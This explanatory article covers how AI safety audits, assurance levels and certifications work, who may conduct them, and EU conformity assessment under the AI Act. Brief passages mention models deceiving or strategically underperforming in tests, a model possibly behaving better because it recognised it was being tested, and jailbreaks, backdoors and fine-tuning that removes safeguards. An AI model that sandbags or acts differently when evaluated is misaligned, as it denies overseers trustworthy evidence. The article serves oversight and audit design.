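# How AI safety audits and assurance status are conferred, and who qualifies as an auditor

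## Audits, evaluations, certificates and the parties involved

An AI safety audit examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. Outside auditors have examined company accounts, aircraft and food supply chains for decades. Rules about who may audit AI are new where they exist at all, but people already describe systems and developers as "audited", "certified" or "independently verified".

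On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. In this voluntary one-page document they promised, among other things, to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". The National Law Review pointed out that the document contains no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and gives the government no part in choosing or approving auditors. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would "hire an external auditor" by the end of the year. The terms reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) again include no criteria for choosing one. Seven AI companies had made a similar promise to the White House in July 2023, when they said independent experts would do part of their security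 testing. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted then that the commitments lacked any detail on who would audit the technology.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two quite different jobs, and a company could keep its promise by hiring either.

### One claim in four pairs of hands

Suppose a developer announces that its new model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. A tester, an auditor, a certifier and an accreditor would each do something different with that claim.

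The tester carries out an evaluation, which is a test or study of what an AI system can do or tends to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most capable models, defines the word broadly enough to include studies of the organisation as well as the model. The tester might put several hundred questions about pathogens to the model, first as customers will get it and then with most of its safeguards removed, since refusals reveal little about what the model knows. Or the tester might compare people who attempt a harmless laboratory task with and without the model's help. Either study yields a measurement, and the tester can complete the evaluation without deciding whether the measured amount of help is tolerable.

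To reach a conclusion, an auditor has to start with the wording of the claim. No finite number of tests can prove that a model will not help *anyone*, so the auditor needs a claim with clear limits, for instance that the model on sale, with its safeguards on, gives an untrained person no more help than a search engine does. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean checking whether one specific claim of this kind is true. An audit, as they define it, can include verification but also covers the organisation's activities, records and technologies, which it can measure against a standard as well as against the company's own statements.

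The auditor of the biological-weapons claim would read the tester's results, then check whether the developer tested the same version it later released and whether anyone softened or left out a bad result. The auditor would also check whether the company runs a less guarded version internally or sells one to selected customers, and whether a thief could copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and remove the safeguards. This requires evaluation logs, approval emails, board minutes and interviews with staff. The auditor then writes a conclusion and states the conditions under which it holds, because an update to the model can make a correct finding misleading within days or weeks.

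The choice of criteria matters as much as the investigation. If our developer had claimed only that it "thought about safety" before release, an auditor could confirm the claim, but no one would learn anything useful. Brundage and colleagues raise this problem, which is why they want auditors to assess companies against the law, their own published policies and good industry practice, as well as checking their claims.

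A certifier issues a written statement that a product, person or management system meets a standard. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024) quotes ISO/IEC 17000:2020, the international vocabulary for such work, which defines certification as "third party attestation" about the object being assessed. The certifier of our claim would therefore need a published standard specifying which biosecurity tests to run and what counts as a pass. Without one, the certifier might still be able to certify the developer's management system, meaning that the company has an orderly process for handling weapons risks. That would be useful, but it would not show that the model is safe, and a buyer who sees only the word "certified" could easily miss the difference.

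Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or assessor is competent and impartial. The accreditor therefore examines the certifier, not the model, checking whether it employs people who understand both pathogens and language models, treats all its clients alike, and has business ties to the developer. In a report on AI accountability, the US telecommunications agency NTIA described two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), then in draft, that make the same distinction. ISO/IEC 42001 covers companies' AI management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the organisations that audit and certify those systems.

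Audits, evaluations and certificates are meant to provide assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim, to people who cannot check the claim themselves. A developer has an *assurance status* once others treat it, or its system, as audited, certified or verified. *Conferral* is the act, or the pattern of recognition, that gives the developer that status. A favourable report does not confer status if no insurer, buyer or public agency takes notice of it.

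### Rival uses of the same words

Writers on AI do not use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" consistently. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) explains that in ISO's standards, an "audit" concerns processes and an "evaluation" concerns products. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) nearly reverses this usage, with "audit" meaning an examination of the technology and "assurance" an examination of both technology and process. It adopts "assurance" partly for its tone, on the grounds that "audit" suggests something retrospective and punitive that follows a failure. A developer that calls itself audited could therefore mean that somebody tested its model or that somebody read its procedures.

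Many research papers also use the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, sets three conditions for an audit: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an examination of system-level risks at the system level. Most of the audits it reviewed had no external, independent auditor. Their criteria varied widely, and more than two-thirds spread responsibility across several actors. The review concludes that this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing. However, over 66% of the "audits" were concepts or proposals, so the finding is better evidence of how researchers use the word than of what paying clients receive.

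The terms for the parties cause at least as much confusion. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors, gives the conventional scheme. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner does the audit or hires someone to do it, usually to check that the seller has kept to the contract. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an ostensibly independent body that takes on the work specifically as an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead distinguishes internal, external and third-party auditors, and *Pragmatic auditing* defines the parties in a third way. The table applies the three sets of definitions to people who might examine the biological-weapons claim.

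| Who examines the claim | *Outsider Oversight* | *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | *Pragmatic auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team that built the model | First-party | Internal | First-party |
| Another team in the same company | First-party | Internal | Second-party |
| A customer with inside information | Second-party | Third-party | Second-party |
| An outside firm that the developer pays, with inside access | Third-party, though some dispute the word "external" | External | Third-party |
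| A journalist or non-profit with public access only | Oversight, but not conventionally an audit | Third-party | "Black box audit" |

The fourth row matters most in practice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls an auditor external if the organisation hires it, and third-party only if the organisation does not. *Outsider Oversight* uses "external" as the stricter term, requiring that there be no employment or contractual tie, and "third-party" as the looser one. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* cites a definition of third-party auditors that rules out any contract with the audit target. The signatories of the Accord have agreed to "hire" an "external" auditor, which would not produce a third-party audit under the definitions in the first and third papers.

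In its simplest sense, the term means an audit by an outside body with no stake in the result. Whether a firm that relies on the developer's fees qualifies depends on the contract, the share of its income at risk and its other business with the developer, which readers can't tell from the term alone.

### Who does what, and for whom

Any such arrangement has five roles, though their names vary. The *auditee* is the company whose system or practices are being examined, and it holds nearly all the evidence. The *auditor* examines that evidence. A *standard-setter* writes the criteria, which for the biological-weapons claim means deciding how much help is too much. An *overseer* watches the auditors. In American financial auditing, this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers, inspects and can discipline audit firms. The *relying public* is everyone who acts on the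 conclusion without having seen the evidence.

One organisation can hold two of these roles, which deserves suspicion when the auditee also sets the standard. The Accord's signatories have agreed to develop safety standards together. According to a Brazilian news report, TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and they stressed the need for standards for auditing internal safety controls. Developers know their systems best, so it is hard to keep them out of the drafting. But if the standard is weak, even a fully independent auditor who applies it honestly will report a pass.

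The relying public also includes groups with different needs. An insurer wants data to set a premium. A hospital or ministry that buys the model wants to be able to show later that it took reasonable care. Someone who has never used the model but would still be exposed to the pathogen only needs the claim to be true. A second-party audit may satisfy the ministry, whose own staff can ask about the uses it has in mind. It does little for the bystander, who has no contract with anyone involved and will probably never see the findings.

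### Why outsiders cannot check for themselves

Developers cannot settle the biological-weapons claim by publishing everything and letting readers judge. They already withhold some details of how they think an attacker might use a model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because the details could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues note that a company may also use its most dangerous systems only internally, or give some customers versions with fewer guardrails, and tests of the public product don't cover those systems. They also expect more capable models to give deceptive answers or strategically underperform in tests, which makes outputs alone less reliable as evidence. Even with access to every document, most readers lack the expertise to interpret them.

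The developer has the documents and expertise to judge whether its product is safe, but the people who want to release it have influence over the staff who must make that judgment. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early. A careless company can publish the same statement about biological weapons as a careful one without paying for precautions, and buyers who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to pay more for care.

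Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outsiders with access notice what insiders miss. It is weaker evidence that a stranger can trust a published audit conclusion, because the developers acted on findings they could check for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, or might do so, and who therefore stand to gain from demand for audits. The paper's argument from private evidence seems sound regardless of who makes it, but its estimate of how much auditing the world needs deserves more caution.

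An audit shifts the problem of trust from the model to the audit itself. Readers must now judge whether the audit was any good, and they are nearly as poorly placed to do that as to judge whether the model is safe. A thorough auditor and a lazy one can both write that they found no evidence of meaningful help with biological weapons. The board reads the full report, but outsiders may get only a summary or a redacted version. Under the Accord, they may get nothing, because the companies did not promise to publish anything. Financial auditors have long faced an "expectations gap" because the public takes a clean audit as a guarantee that there is no fraud, while the auditor's mandate is narrower.

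NTIA suggested that openness about an audit's methods and goals "may be the most important check on quality". That seems right for many subjects, but openness works least well for claims like the one about biological weapons, where a full account of the method would reveal scenarios that the developer is right to keep secret. Brundage and colleagues propose a graded scale, the AI Assurance Levels, so that a report shows how much the auditor could establish, but the reader must still trust whoever assigns the grade. Research across several industries, which they cite in favour of auditing, shows that audits raise the *perceived* credibility of a company's claims. But if readers cannot tell good audits from bad ones, a bad audit may reassure them just as much as a good one.

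The reader therefore has to rely on facts about the auditor, namely its standing and its fitness. Standing is the ability to grant a status that others will honour. An official authority can grant one directly or designate bodies to do so, as EU member states do for product assessment and as California's laws of September 2026 provide for AI auditors. A status can also rest on recognition alone, if enough developers, buyers and other evaluators trust the auditor's findings. Fitness is the knowledge and independence that a person or firm needs to audit well. A person or firm can have one without the other. A university laboratory may understand pathogens and language models better than any designated body and still have no power to certify anything, while a government could designate a firm whose staff have never run a biosecurity test.

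## What an assurance status asserts, and how strongly

Whether a model counts as audited depends on what other people accept, while how much it helps someone trying to grow a pathogen depends on the model, its safeguards and the person using it. Buyers can therefore honour a certificate for a dangerous model, and a developer can sell a harmless one that nobody has examined.

### How a model comes to count as assured

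In *Social Ontology*, the philosopher John Searle (2006) gives a general account of facts that hold only because people accept them. He calls them observer-relative, in contrast to observer-independent facts, such as those about mass or gravity, which would hold even if no conscious being had ever existed. A twenty-dollar bill, for example, is money only because people treat it as money. Still, someone who takes a twenty for a fifty is mistaken, and a buyer can be just as mistaken about whether a firm holds a certificate.

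Searle gives such facts the form "X counts as Y in context C". His example is a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall decays until only a line of stones remains, but people still treat the line as a boundary they may not cross. The wall kept people out by its height, whereas the stones do so only because everyone accepts them. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens is like the wall, because it works whether or not anyone believes in it. A certificate is more like the line of stones, since it gets a developer into a government tender because officials honour it and does not stop the model from answering anything.

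People who accept a status also accept the rights and duties that go with it, which Searle calls deontic powers. The owner of a house has authority over it and must pay tax on it. The developer of a certified model may gain the right to bid for a contract or print the certifier's mark, and may take on a duty to report changes. These powers depend on context, so a regulator may give no weight to a certificate that an insurer relies on.

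The formula can also be applied to its own results. In Searle's example, certain noises count as a sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, and the promise counts as a contract. In the AI case, a batch of test runs might count as an evaluation, an auditor's examination of that evaluation as an audit, and the audit as proof that a hospital took reasonable care when it bought the model. The hospital's lawyers deal with the last step and will probably never look at the test runs. If those runs were poor, the hospital will have learned very little about the model, even if every later step followed the rules.

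A status isn't visible, so people use what Searle calls status indicators, such as passports, wedding rings and police uniforms. Drawing on the economist Hernando de Soto, he observes that these indicators can come to have effects of their own. In countries such as Egypt, many people hold land that their neighbours recognise as theirs, but they cannot borrow against it because they have no title deed. A careful AI developer without a certificate could be in a similar position when a buyer insists on one.

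Searle's formula does not specify who confers a status on a particular occasion or what they are responding to. The philosopher Ásta addresses this in *Categories We Live By*, a book about social categories such as gender and race. According to the summary in *Conferrals as Social Acts* (Mašala, 2025), she holds that people confer these categories on a person through concrete acts, based on more basic properties that they perceive or imagine, rather than simply finding the categories in the person.

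Ásta's standard example comes from baseball. The umpire tries to judge whether the ball passed through the strike zone, but the pitch is a strike because the umpire sees it as one and calls it, even if the ball was slightly outside. Ásta calls this kind of status institutional because the person who confers it needs authority, which the rules of baseball give to the umpire. Other statuses are communal, such as being cool at a school. Nobody appoints the people who confer that status. They need only enough standing among the other pupils for those pupils to start treating someone the way they do.

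Ásta writes about social categories, and the application of her account to AI audits is this reference's own. The table shows her five questions applied to a strike and to two kinds of assurance status.

| | Strike in baseball | Certificate under an official scheme | Reputation as "independently tested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property conferred | Being a strike | Being certified | Being independently tested |
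| Who confers it | The umpire | A certifier with official authority | Evaluators, buyers and commentators whose judgement others follow |
| By what act | The call | Issuing the certificate | Citing the test, buying on the strength of it, repeating the description |
| When | Just after the pitch | On the date of issue | Gradually, with no fixed date |
| Property they try to track | The ball's path through the strike zone | Conformity with the standard | Competent, honest testing with a tolerable result |

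Assurance status can be institutional, like a certificate that its issuer can revoke, or communal, like a reputation, which nobody has the power to revoke. A company that hires an auditor under the White House Accord gains at most communal status, because no official chooses or approves the auditor. An auditor that California designates under its law SB 813 has institutional status but may still have a poor reputation among specialists.

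A mistaken audit differs from a mistaken umpire's call in baseball. The umpire's call still settles the count, which is what the players care about, whereas people who rely on an audit care about the property the auditor was trying to assess. If the auditor misjudged the model, the report does not make it any less useful to an attacker.

### The parts of a status

A reader learns little from the word "audited" alone. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, its level of assurance, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them. It also helps to specify what holds the status, which criteria the auditor applied and when the finding holds. An assurance status then has six parts: a bearer, a claim, criteria, a scope, a date and a strength.

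The *bearer* is whatever has the status. It may be one version of a model, a product built around that model, a company's management system or the company itself. Searle points out that a corporation need not be a physical object, since the law can create one by declaration. An auditor can send a model ten thousand questions, but can examine a company only through its people, records, equipment and products.

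The *claim* is what the auditor concluded about the bearer, and the *criteria* are what the auditor measured it against. The *scope* is which risks and systems the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to cover four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of data and models or tampering with them, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. A clean finding on biological weapons covers only part of the misuse group. The *date* should come with the conditions under which the finding expires. *Strength* is how confident the auditor is in the claim and how much the auditor had to take on trust.

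For the biological-weapons claim, an auditor might fill in all six parts as follows. On 1 March, version 4 of the model, as customers use it, with safeguards on, gave untrained people no more help with twelve specified laboratory tasks than a search engine did. The auditor worked for three weeks, could only send questions and read answers, accepted the developer's account of how it trained the model, and did not examine versions that staff use internally. The finding lapses when the developer changes the model or its filters. A press officer might shorten this to "independently audited for biological risk", which omits nearly everything a sceptical reader would want to check.

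The level of assurance is also separate from whether the auditor's conclusion is favourable. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. In practice, published findings will probably tend to be favourable, because the company can fix problems before the auditor publishes.

### What auditors can learn from each kind of access

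The strength of an audit's conclusion depends heavily on what the developer let the auditor see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With *black-box* access, the auditor can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, much as a customer can. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With *white-box* access, the auditor can examine everything inside the model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result), and can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further. *Outside-the-box* access covers documents, source code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

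Staff are another source of evidence. Brundage and colleagues list interviews with executives, board members and the people who run particular processes, as well as attendance at meetings and casual conversations. An auditor who has read a release policy may still need to interview the engineers to find out whether anyone follows it.

Writers draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access in different places. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues describe access at their lowest assurance level as black-box, but it includes the model's written reasoning steps and its raw scores for possible next words, which their glossary gives as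 examples of grey-box access. A list of what the auditor could do is more informative than any of these labels.

#### The case against query-only audits

A finite number of tests can prove only a limited amount about a system, and this limit most affects auditors who can only run tests. Casper and colleagues point out that such auditors cannot guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions.

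Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 prompts at random from those that customers send, and the model gives no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly one in a thousand. If customers send 100 million prompts a day, there could still be about 100,000 dangerous answers daily. This bound holds only if the auditor sampled at random, graded every answer correctly and tested a model that behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. It also covers only ordinary customers, because attackers search for prompts that work, and those may be far too rare to turn up in any sample.

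Auditors search deliberately for flaws rather than sampling blindly, which helps, but their results then depend on their skill at finding them. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour). They also point out that a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

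With access to a model's internals, an auditor can use gradients to calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing at them. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which can bring back abilities that safety training has suppressed. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed almost all of a language model's safeguards. For the biological-weapons claim, fine-tuning could show whether the model lacks the knowledge or merely declines to share it.

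A model's internals can sometimes also provide evidence that a problem is *absent*, which query tests are worst at showing. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' biases. An auditor could compare a model's answers to conservatives and liberals, but could not rule out having missed a topic on which it panders. With white-box access, the auditor could train a classifier to guess a user's politics from the model's internal activations. If no classifier succeeded, the model would seem to have no basis for treating the two groups differently. That would be stronger evidence than any list of even-handed answers, although the failure might also mean that the auditor built a poor classifier.

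*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under examination. This is compatible with the case against query-only audits. A model can behave quite differently from how documents describe it, and only tests will reveal the difference. But the paper goes too far in claiming that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, said Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have shown low rates of deception partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

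White-box access doesn't provide proof either. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, and that nobody has yet worked out how to apply the most thorough ones to large models. Showing that query-only audits cannot support strong conclusions does not establish that audits with access to the weights can.

#### Security and time

Developers have reasons to limit auditors' access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities of output words may be able to work out details of the model's size and architecture. Leaked details of an auditor's successful attacks could help real attackers. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests through an interface on the developer's own servers, so that the weights never leave, or hosting auditors on site. They compare this with nuclear inspection, for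 which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They concede that designing an interface flexible enough for auditors and secure enough for developers is an open research problem.

The time evaluators have also limits what they can conclude. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations of models. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. When the evaluation organisation METR tested an OpenAI model, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results, which helps an evaluator somewhat, but far less than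 seeing those results would.

Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, which run from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. These levels describe what the evaluator received, unlike the similarly named AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far others can rely on the auditor's conclusion.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

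Auditors in other industries distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 start from that distinction and add two stronger grades. At each higher level, auditors rely less on the company's word and examine more of the company. They can catch mistakes at all four levels, and at the upper two they also try to catch deliberate deception.

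**AAL-1, limited assurance**, covers a single system and takes from a few weeks to a few months. The auditors can query several versions of the model and switch off the filters that block certain inputs and outputs. They also get an organisation chart, interviews with key staff about reporting lines, and signed statements about how the company trained the model. They can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They will probably miss abilities that take skill to draw out, and they can't tell whether staff do what the documents describe or whether the company has chosen not to mention a model. Brundage and colleagues give the sample conclusion "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", which they would present along with the audit's length,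 three weeks, and the kind of access the auditors had. They admit that some professions would not call work at this level an audit.

At **AAL-2, moderate assurance**, the auditors spend months or more on one or several systems and on the company's wider practices. They have grey-box access, can remove every safeguard, and see samples of training logs, records of past incidents and the company's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe. They interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams. The main change from AAL-1 is that they base their conclusions on evidence they gathered themselves. They re-run some of the company's tests to see whether the results match, look for signs that the model underperforms on purpose, and check that the model they examined is the one the company deploys. They can therefore detect carelessness, cherry-picked results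 and, in the areas they sample, policies that staff ignore. They still assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could miss a hidden training run or a well-organised fraud.

**AAL-3, high assurance**, resembles permanent supervision more than an inspection. A lead auditor stays for several years, brings in specialist subcontractors, has white-box access to all models and may examine any system, process or decision. The auditors watch major training runs and releases as they happen. They also track what the company's chips were doing, known as compute accounting, to look for large undeclared training runs. They should catch most concealment and corner-cutting. An extremely sophisticated deception could still succeed if the company had compromised the monitoring equipment or if several parties colluded. Brundage and colleagues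 accept that anyone who thinks the company would cheat at any opportunity should not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

**AAL-4, very high assurance**, borrows from arms control. One intended use is checking whether the United States and China are keeping to shared safety standards. Several audit teams, chosen independently of one another, would monitor the company continuously and inspect it at short notice. Chips would produce cryptographic evidence of what they ran, inspectors would take some apart to look for tampering, and employees could earn bounties for reporting undeclared computing power. The auditors should detect even fairly small hidden training runs, but they could still miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

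Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, perhaps those that have released a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. Much of their reasoning is practical. AAL-1 is the highest level that existing practice has reached, and they count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. It also gives outsiders more assurance than the company's own assessment would. AAL-2 relies less on company statements and covers risks beyond a single product. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become workable in early to mid-2026, given some investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but called both dates uncertain.

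Higher assurance levels also cost more. The estimates, given "with very high uncertainty", are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 engagement, and possibly several million dollars a year for the two upper levels. Where an undetected error would do little damage, the extra confidence may not be worth the money.

The case for AAL-1 as a minimum is convincing, provided nobody overstates the assurance it gives. AAL-2 is harder to defend as an adequate level for the leading companies. Brundage and colleagues say that higher levels suit situations where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, and they describe such incentives among frontier developers. By that reasoning, the leading companies should be audited at AAL-3, which was not yet available when the paper was written. AAL-2 is therefore best understood as the strongest level that seemed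 achievable soon, and an audit at that level still depends on the company's good faith.

Each level also combines factors that can vary separately, such as time and access. Auditors who had six months but could only query the model would not fit neatly into any of the four descriptions. "AAL-2" alone is more useful than "audited" alone, but readers still need the other five parts of the status.

### Three hard cases

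#### A model updated the day after its audit

If a developer replaces a model the day after an auditor signs the report, the finding remains true of the old version, but a customer who uses the new one is relying on an audit of a different model.

An assurance status can lapse even if the model's weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues describe "configuration drift", in which the developer keeps the weights but changes the instructions given to the model, loosens a filter or connects a new tool. Any of these can change how dangerous the system is. Even after the weights change, the auditor's findings about how the company handles incidents could reasonably stand for six months or a year.

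Their solution is "live certification". The certificate lists the model version, the safety settings, the route by which customers reach the model, and the changes that would require a new review. After such a change, the certifier flags or downgrades the certificate until the change has been reviewed. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval. But developers update AI systems far more often than manufacturers update aircraft, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for which changes matter. Hardly any system would stay certified for long if every update counted, but if only major releases did, a developer could weaken a safeguard in small steps and keep its certificate.

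The same problem can arise before the auditor signs. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before release, in which case the evaluators will have tested a version that no customer will use. An AAL-2 auditor would check for this, while an AAL-1 auditor might have to rely on the developer's account.

A developer's social status as "audited" can continue after the basis for it is gone. In later work, Searle argues that people maintain institutional facts by continuing to represent them as existing, as a developer does when it leaves "independently audited" on its website after the claim has lost its basis. If the status is a certificate, the certifier can withdraw it, but if it is only a reputation, someone has to notice the change and persuade everybody else that it matters.

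#### A company certificate advertised as product safety

Suppose a certifier confirms that a developer's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, and the developer then advertises its chatbot as "certified safe". The certificate is real, but the advertisement misstates both what was certified (the management system) and what the certifier confirmed about it (that it meets the standard).

In Ásta's terms, there are now two conferrals. The certifier conferred an institutional status after checking the company's procedures for certain properties. Customers who believe the advertisement confer a communal status, "safe product", although nobody has examined the property they think they are tracking. The certificate serves as the indicator for both. Financial auditors face an expectations gap in which the public usually overestimates an audit even when the company hasn't advertised it.

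Brundage and colleagues argue that the company is the best level at which to form a confident conclusion. The audit they have in mind examines the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. The developer might cite them in defence of certifying its management system, but that certification covers mainly governance. A company can document its risk meetings perfectly and still sell a model that helps with biological weapons, if the people in those meetings misjudged the risk. Even an audit of the whole company would not automatically establish whether each product is safe, since the auditor may have only sampled them.

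A company could accurately advertise, "Our process for managing AI risks meets ISO/IEC 42001; the certifier did not test this chatbot," but a marketing department seems unlikely to choose that wording. A buyer who sees only a shorter claim can ask for the certificate and check what it lists as certified.

#### A clean report that left out internal models

An auditor can find no serious problems with a developer's public model without ever examining a more capable model that the developer's own engineers use with fewer safeguards and broader permissions. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the error of auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one elsewhere. In their view, the favourable finding is misleading, though not false, when people treat it as representative of the company.

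The omission matters for the biological-weapons claim because an employee could misuse the internal model or a thief could copy it, even though no customer can use it. Brundage and colleagues say at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

Whether the auditor did anything wrong depends on the scope and the reason for the exclusion. An AAL-1 auditor examines one system, so leaving out internal models is normal at that level, and the report is sound if the auditor states the exclusion prominently. Anyone who then announces that "the company" passed is at fault. But if the auditor asked to see the internal model and the developer refused without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already allow. A report that lists a refusal as "out of scope" hides what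 may be the auditor's most important finding.

Auditors can list only the exclusions they know about. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the developer supplies the inventory of models, and the auditor has limited means of checking that it is complete. Compute accounting at AAL-3 is meant to fill that gap by comparing the training runs the developer declared with the work its chips did. Until auditors can do this reliably, a report without exclusions shows only that the auditor did not know of any.

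## Certificates from notified and accredited bodies

People often accept a certificate from an unfamiliar firm because someone they trust has approved the firm. European product safety law depends on this. A government appoints an authority, the authority approves testing firms, and a manufacturer with a certificate from one of those firms can sell its product throughout the EU. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, uses the same chain for some AI systems. Companies can get their AI management systems certified through a similar private chain.

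### From the notifying authority to the CE mark

Suppose a company makes software that listens to callers on an insurer's claims line and flags those who sound angry or distressed. The AI Act treats this software as high-risk. According to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law covers, such as a medical device, or because its maker intends it for a sensitive use in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Recognising emotions from a voice falls under biometrics.

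Certification starts with a *notifying authority*, the public body that approves assessors in each member state. Governments can largely choose how to organise this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, Cyprus made its Commissioner of Communications both the notifying authority and the market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale. Finland divided the work among several authorities.

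A testing firm then applies to the authority in its own country. *Article 29 Application of a conformity assessment body for notification*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the applicant to describe the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it claims to understand. The applicant must also attach an accreditation certificate "where one exists", so accreditation helps but is not compulsory.

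Since July 2026, the firm has also had to state its claim using codes introduced by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act. To assess the insurer's software, a firm would need code AIB 0203, for emotion recognition, and probably AIH 0202, for machine learning on signals and audio. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, and the firm becomes a *notified body* unless one of them objects. They have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited and two months if it relies on other documents.

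*Article 31*, published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets the conditions for approval. The firm must be independent of the provider (the company that puts the system on the market), the provider's competitors, and anyone else in the business with an economic interest in the system. The firm, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, although the firm may use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations. The firm may not sell consultancy that could conflict with its judgement. It needs liability insurance unless the state bears the liability, and its staff must keep what they learn confidential.

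The firm must also have permanent access to people who know the relevant types of AI, the data they use and the legal requirements. It can subcontract work only if it has enough expertise to evaluate the results itself. These conditions are less precise than those on independence. Article 31 does not require a minimum amount of experience, a degree or an examination, so the notifying authority has to judge whether a firm can test AI well, which may be difficult if the authority is a communications regulator.

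Once the firm is approved, the provider can apply to it, or to any other notified body with the right scope, for an assessment. Under *Annex VII*, also on the AI Act Service Desk, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system (its procedures for designing, developing and testing AI) and the system's technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data. If the provider's evidence is too weak, the notified body can ask for more tests or run its own. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means have failed. In Casper and colleagues' terms, a notified body starts with outside-the-box access and gets white-box access as a last resort.

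After a successful assessment, the notified body issues a certificate. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 44* limits the certificate's validity to four years for systems in the eight listed areas and five years for AI in regulated products. The provider can ask for an extension, which requires a reassessment. While the certificate is valid, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system.

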